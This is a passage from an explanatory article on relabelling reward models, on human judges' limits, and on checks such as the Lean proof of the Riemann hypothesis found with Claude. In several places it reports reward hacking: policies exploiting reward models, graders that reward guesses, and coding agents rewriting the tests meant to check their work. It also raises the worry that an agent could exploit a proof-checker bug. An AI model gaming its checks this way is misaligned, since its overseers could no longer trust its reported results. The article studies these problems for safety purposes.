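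Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or sampling from each round to keep the total number of labels constant.

The policy each round started from also affected the results. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, policies that had learned to exploit the reward model rarely recovered, and the average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting every round from the original policy was most reliable, but it discards earlier progress and limits how much the policy can improve. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, although the worst runs didn't recover.

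Relabelling can also happen almost continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 replies, and the labeller compared the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000 labels of the starting policy's replies. Frequent relabelling also helped considerably when pairs were not chosen by disagreement.

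Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000, with a million labels giving the same result as a billion would under ordinary training. That figure is an extrapolation, which holds only if the curve for ordinary training keeps its shape up to a billion labels, about 5,000 times the 200,000 in their experiment.

They also report that earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Going back to a version from before the decline, or training more slowly, left the policy worse than it could have been. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the decline in their runs.

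### When people can't tell which answer is better

In both experiments, the simulated labeller was much larger than the policy it judged, and Wolf and colleagues' had about 17 times as many parameters. The results therefore show that relabelling works when the judge is more capable than the policy. But once a policy passes the best human demonstration, a person may have to judge work that is better than their own.

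People can often judge work that they couldn't produce. For example, someone who can't steer a robot arm smoothly can still see whether it broke a glass. But each label carries less information as the differences become harder to see. If judges choose the better of two replies 75% of the time, about 16 comparisons are enough to put the expected result two standard errors above chance, compared with about 2,500 if they choose it 52% of the time.

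If judges pick the better reply less than half the time, perhaps because the worse one sounds more confident, extra labels only make the reward model more likely to score the worse reply higher. Shorter training steps don't help either, since the judges would make the same mistake at every step.

Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons will become too hard for people as replies grow more complex. They suggest having an AI explain why one reply is better and a person check the explanation. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly say that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in tasks near or above expert level. With such help, the labels can reflect the model's mistakes as well as the person's. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its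 evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

### Measuring the result

For some tasks, engineers can check success directly, even when nobody could have demonstrated it. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, with no human proof to imitate. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

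The claimed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten pages an hour, one person would need over 12 years of full-time work to read them. One independent checking program accepted the entire proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

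The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that:

- the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles without errors;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

None of this depends on how Claude was trained or on predicting what mathematicians would approve of. A reward model might have given a high score to a beautifully written but false proof.

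The first item on the list still needed human judgement. A program can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, but experts had to decide whether the statement means what mathematicians intend, which in this case they did carefully before the proof appeared. If someone formalises a problem wrongly, a proof of the wrong theorem will be rewarded even if the checker makes no errors.

Checkers can also have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone had asked it to, but he wrote a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof. Requiring several independently written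 checkers to agree also helps, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

A valid proof also isn't necessarily a useful explanation. As Torres points out, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain why the statement is true. If passing them were the only reward, a policy would have no incentive to write proofs that people can follow.

Most automatic checks measure much less than a proof checker does. Wang and colleagues note that a program that compares only the final answer with the correct one, ignoring the reasoning, can reward guesses and invented explanations. Suppose a policy solves 40% of the questions on a test with four options per question and picks answers to the rest at random. It gets 55% right on average, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues also describe coding agents that rewrite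 the tests meant to check their work.

An exact measurement of the wrong quantity would be no better for the robot. Its true reward is the work it does, 10x, minus the breakages, x². If the engineers installed a perfect counter for the work but did not measure the breakages, the optimiser would choose speed 10. The counter would correctly show 100, but the breakages would also be 100, so the true reward would be zero. The engineers would have to measure both, or use a learned reward for the breakages and accept its extrapolation errors.

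Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions as tasks without a reliable automatic check. In these tasks, several results may be acceptable, and their quality can depend on context or on consequences that appear much later. Even where a check exists, it can measure behaviour only after it happens. A failed proof wastes some computing time, but a robot that tries full speed can break what it is carrying before anyone measures the result.
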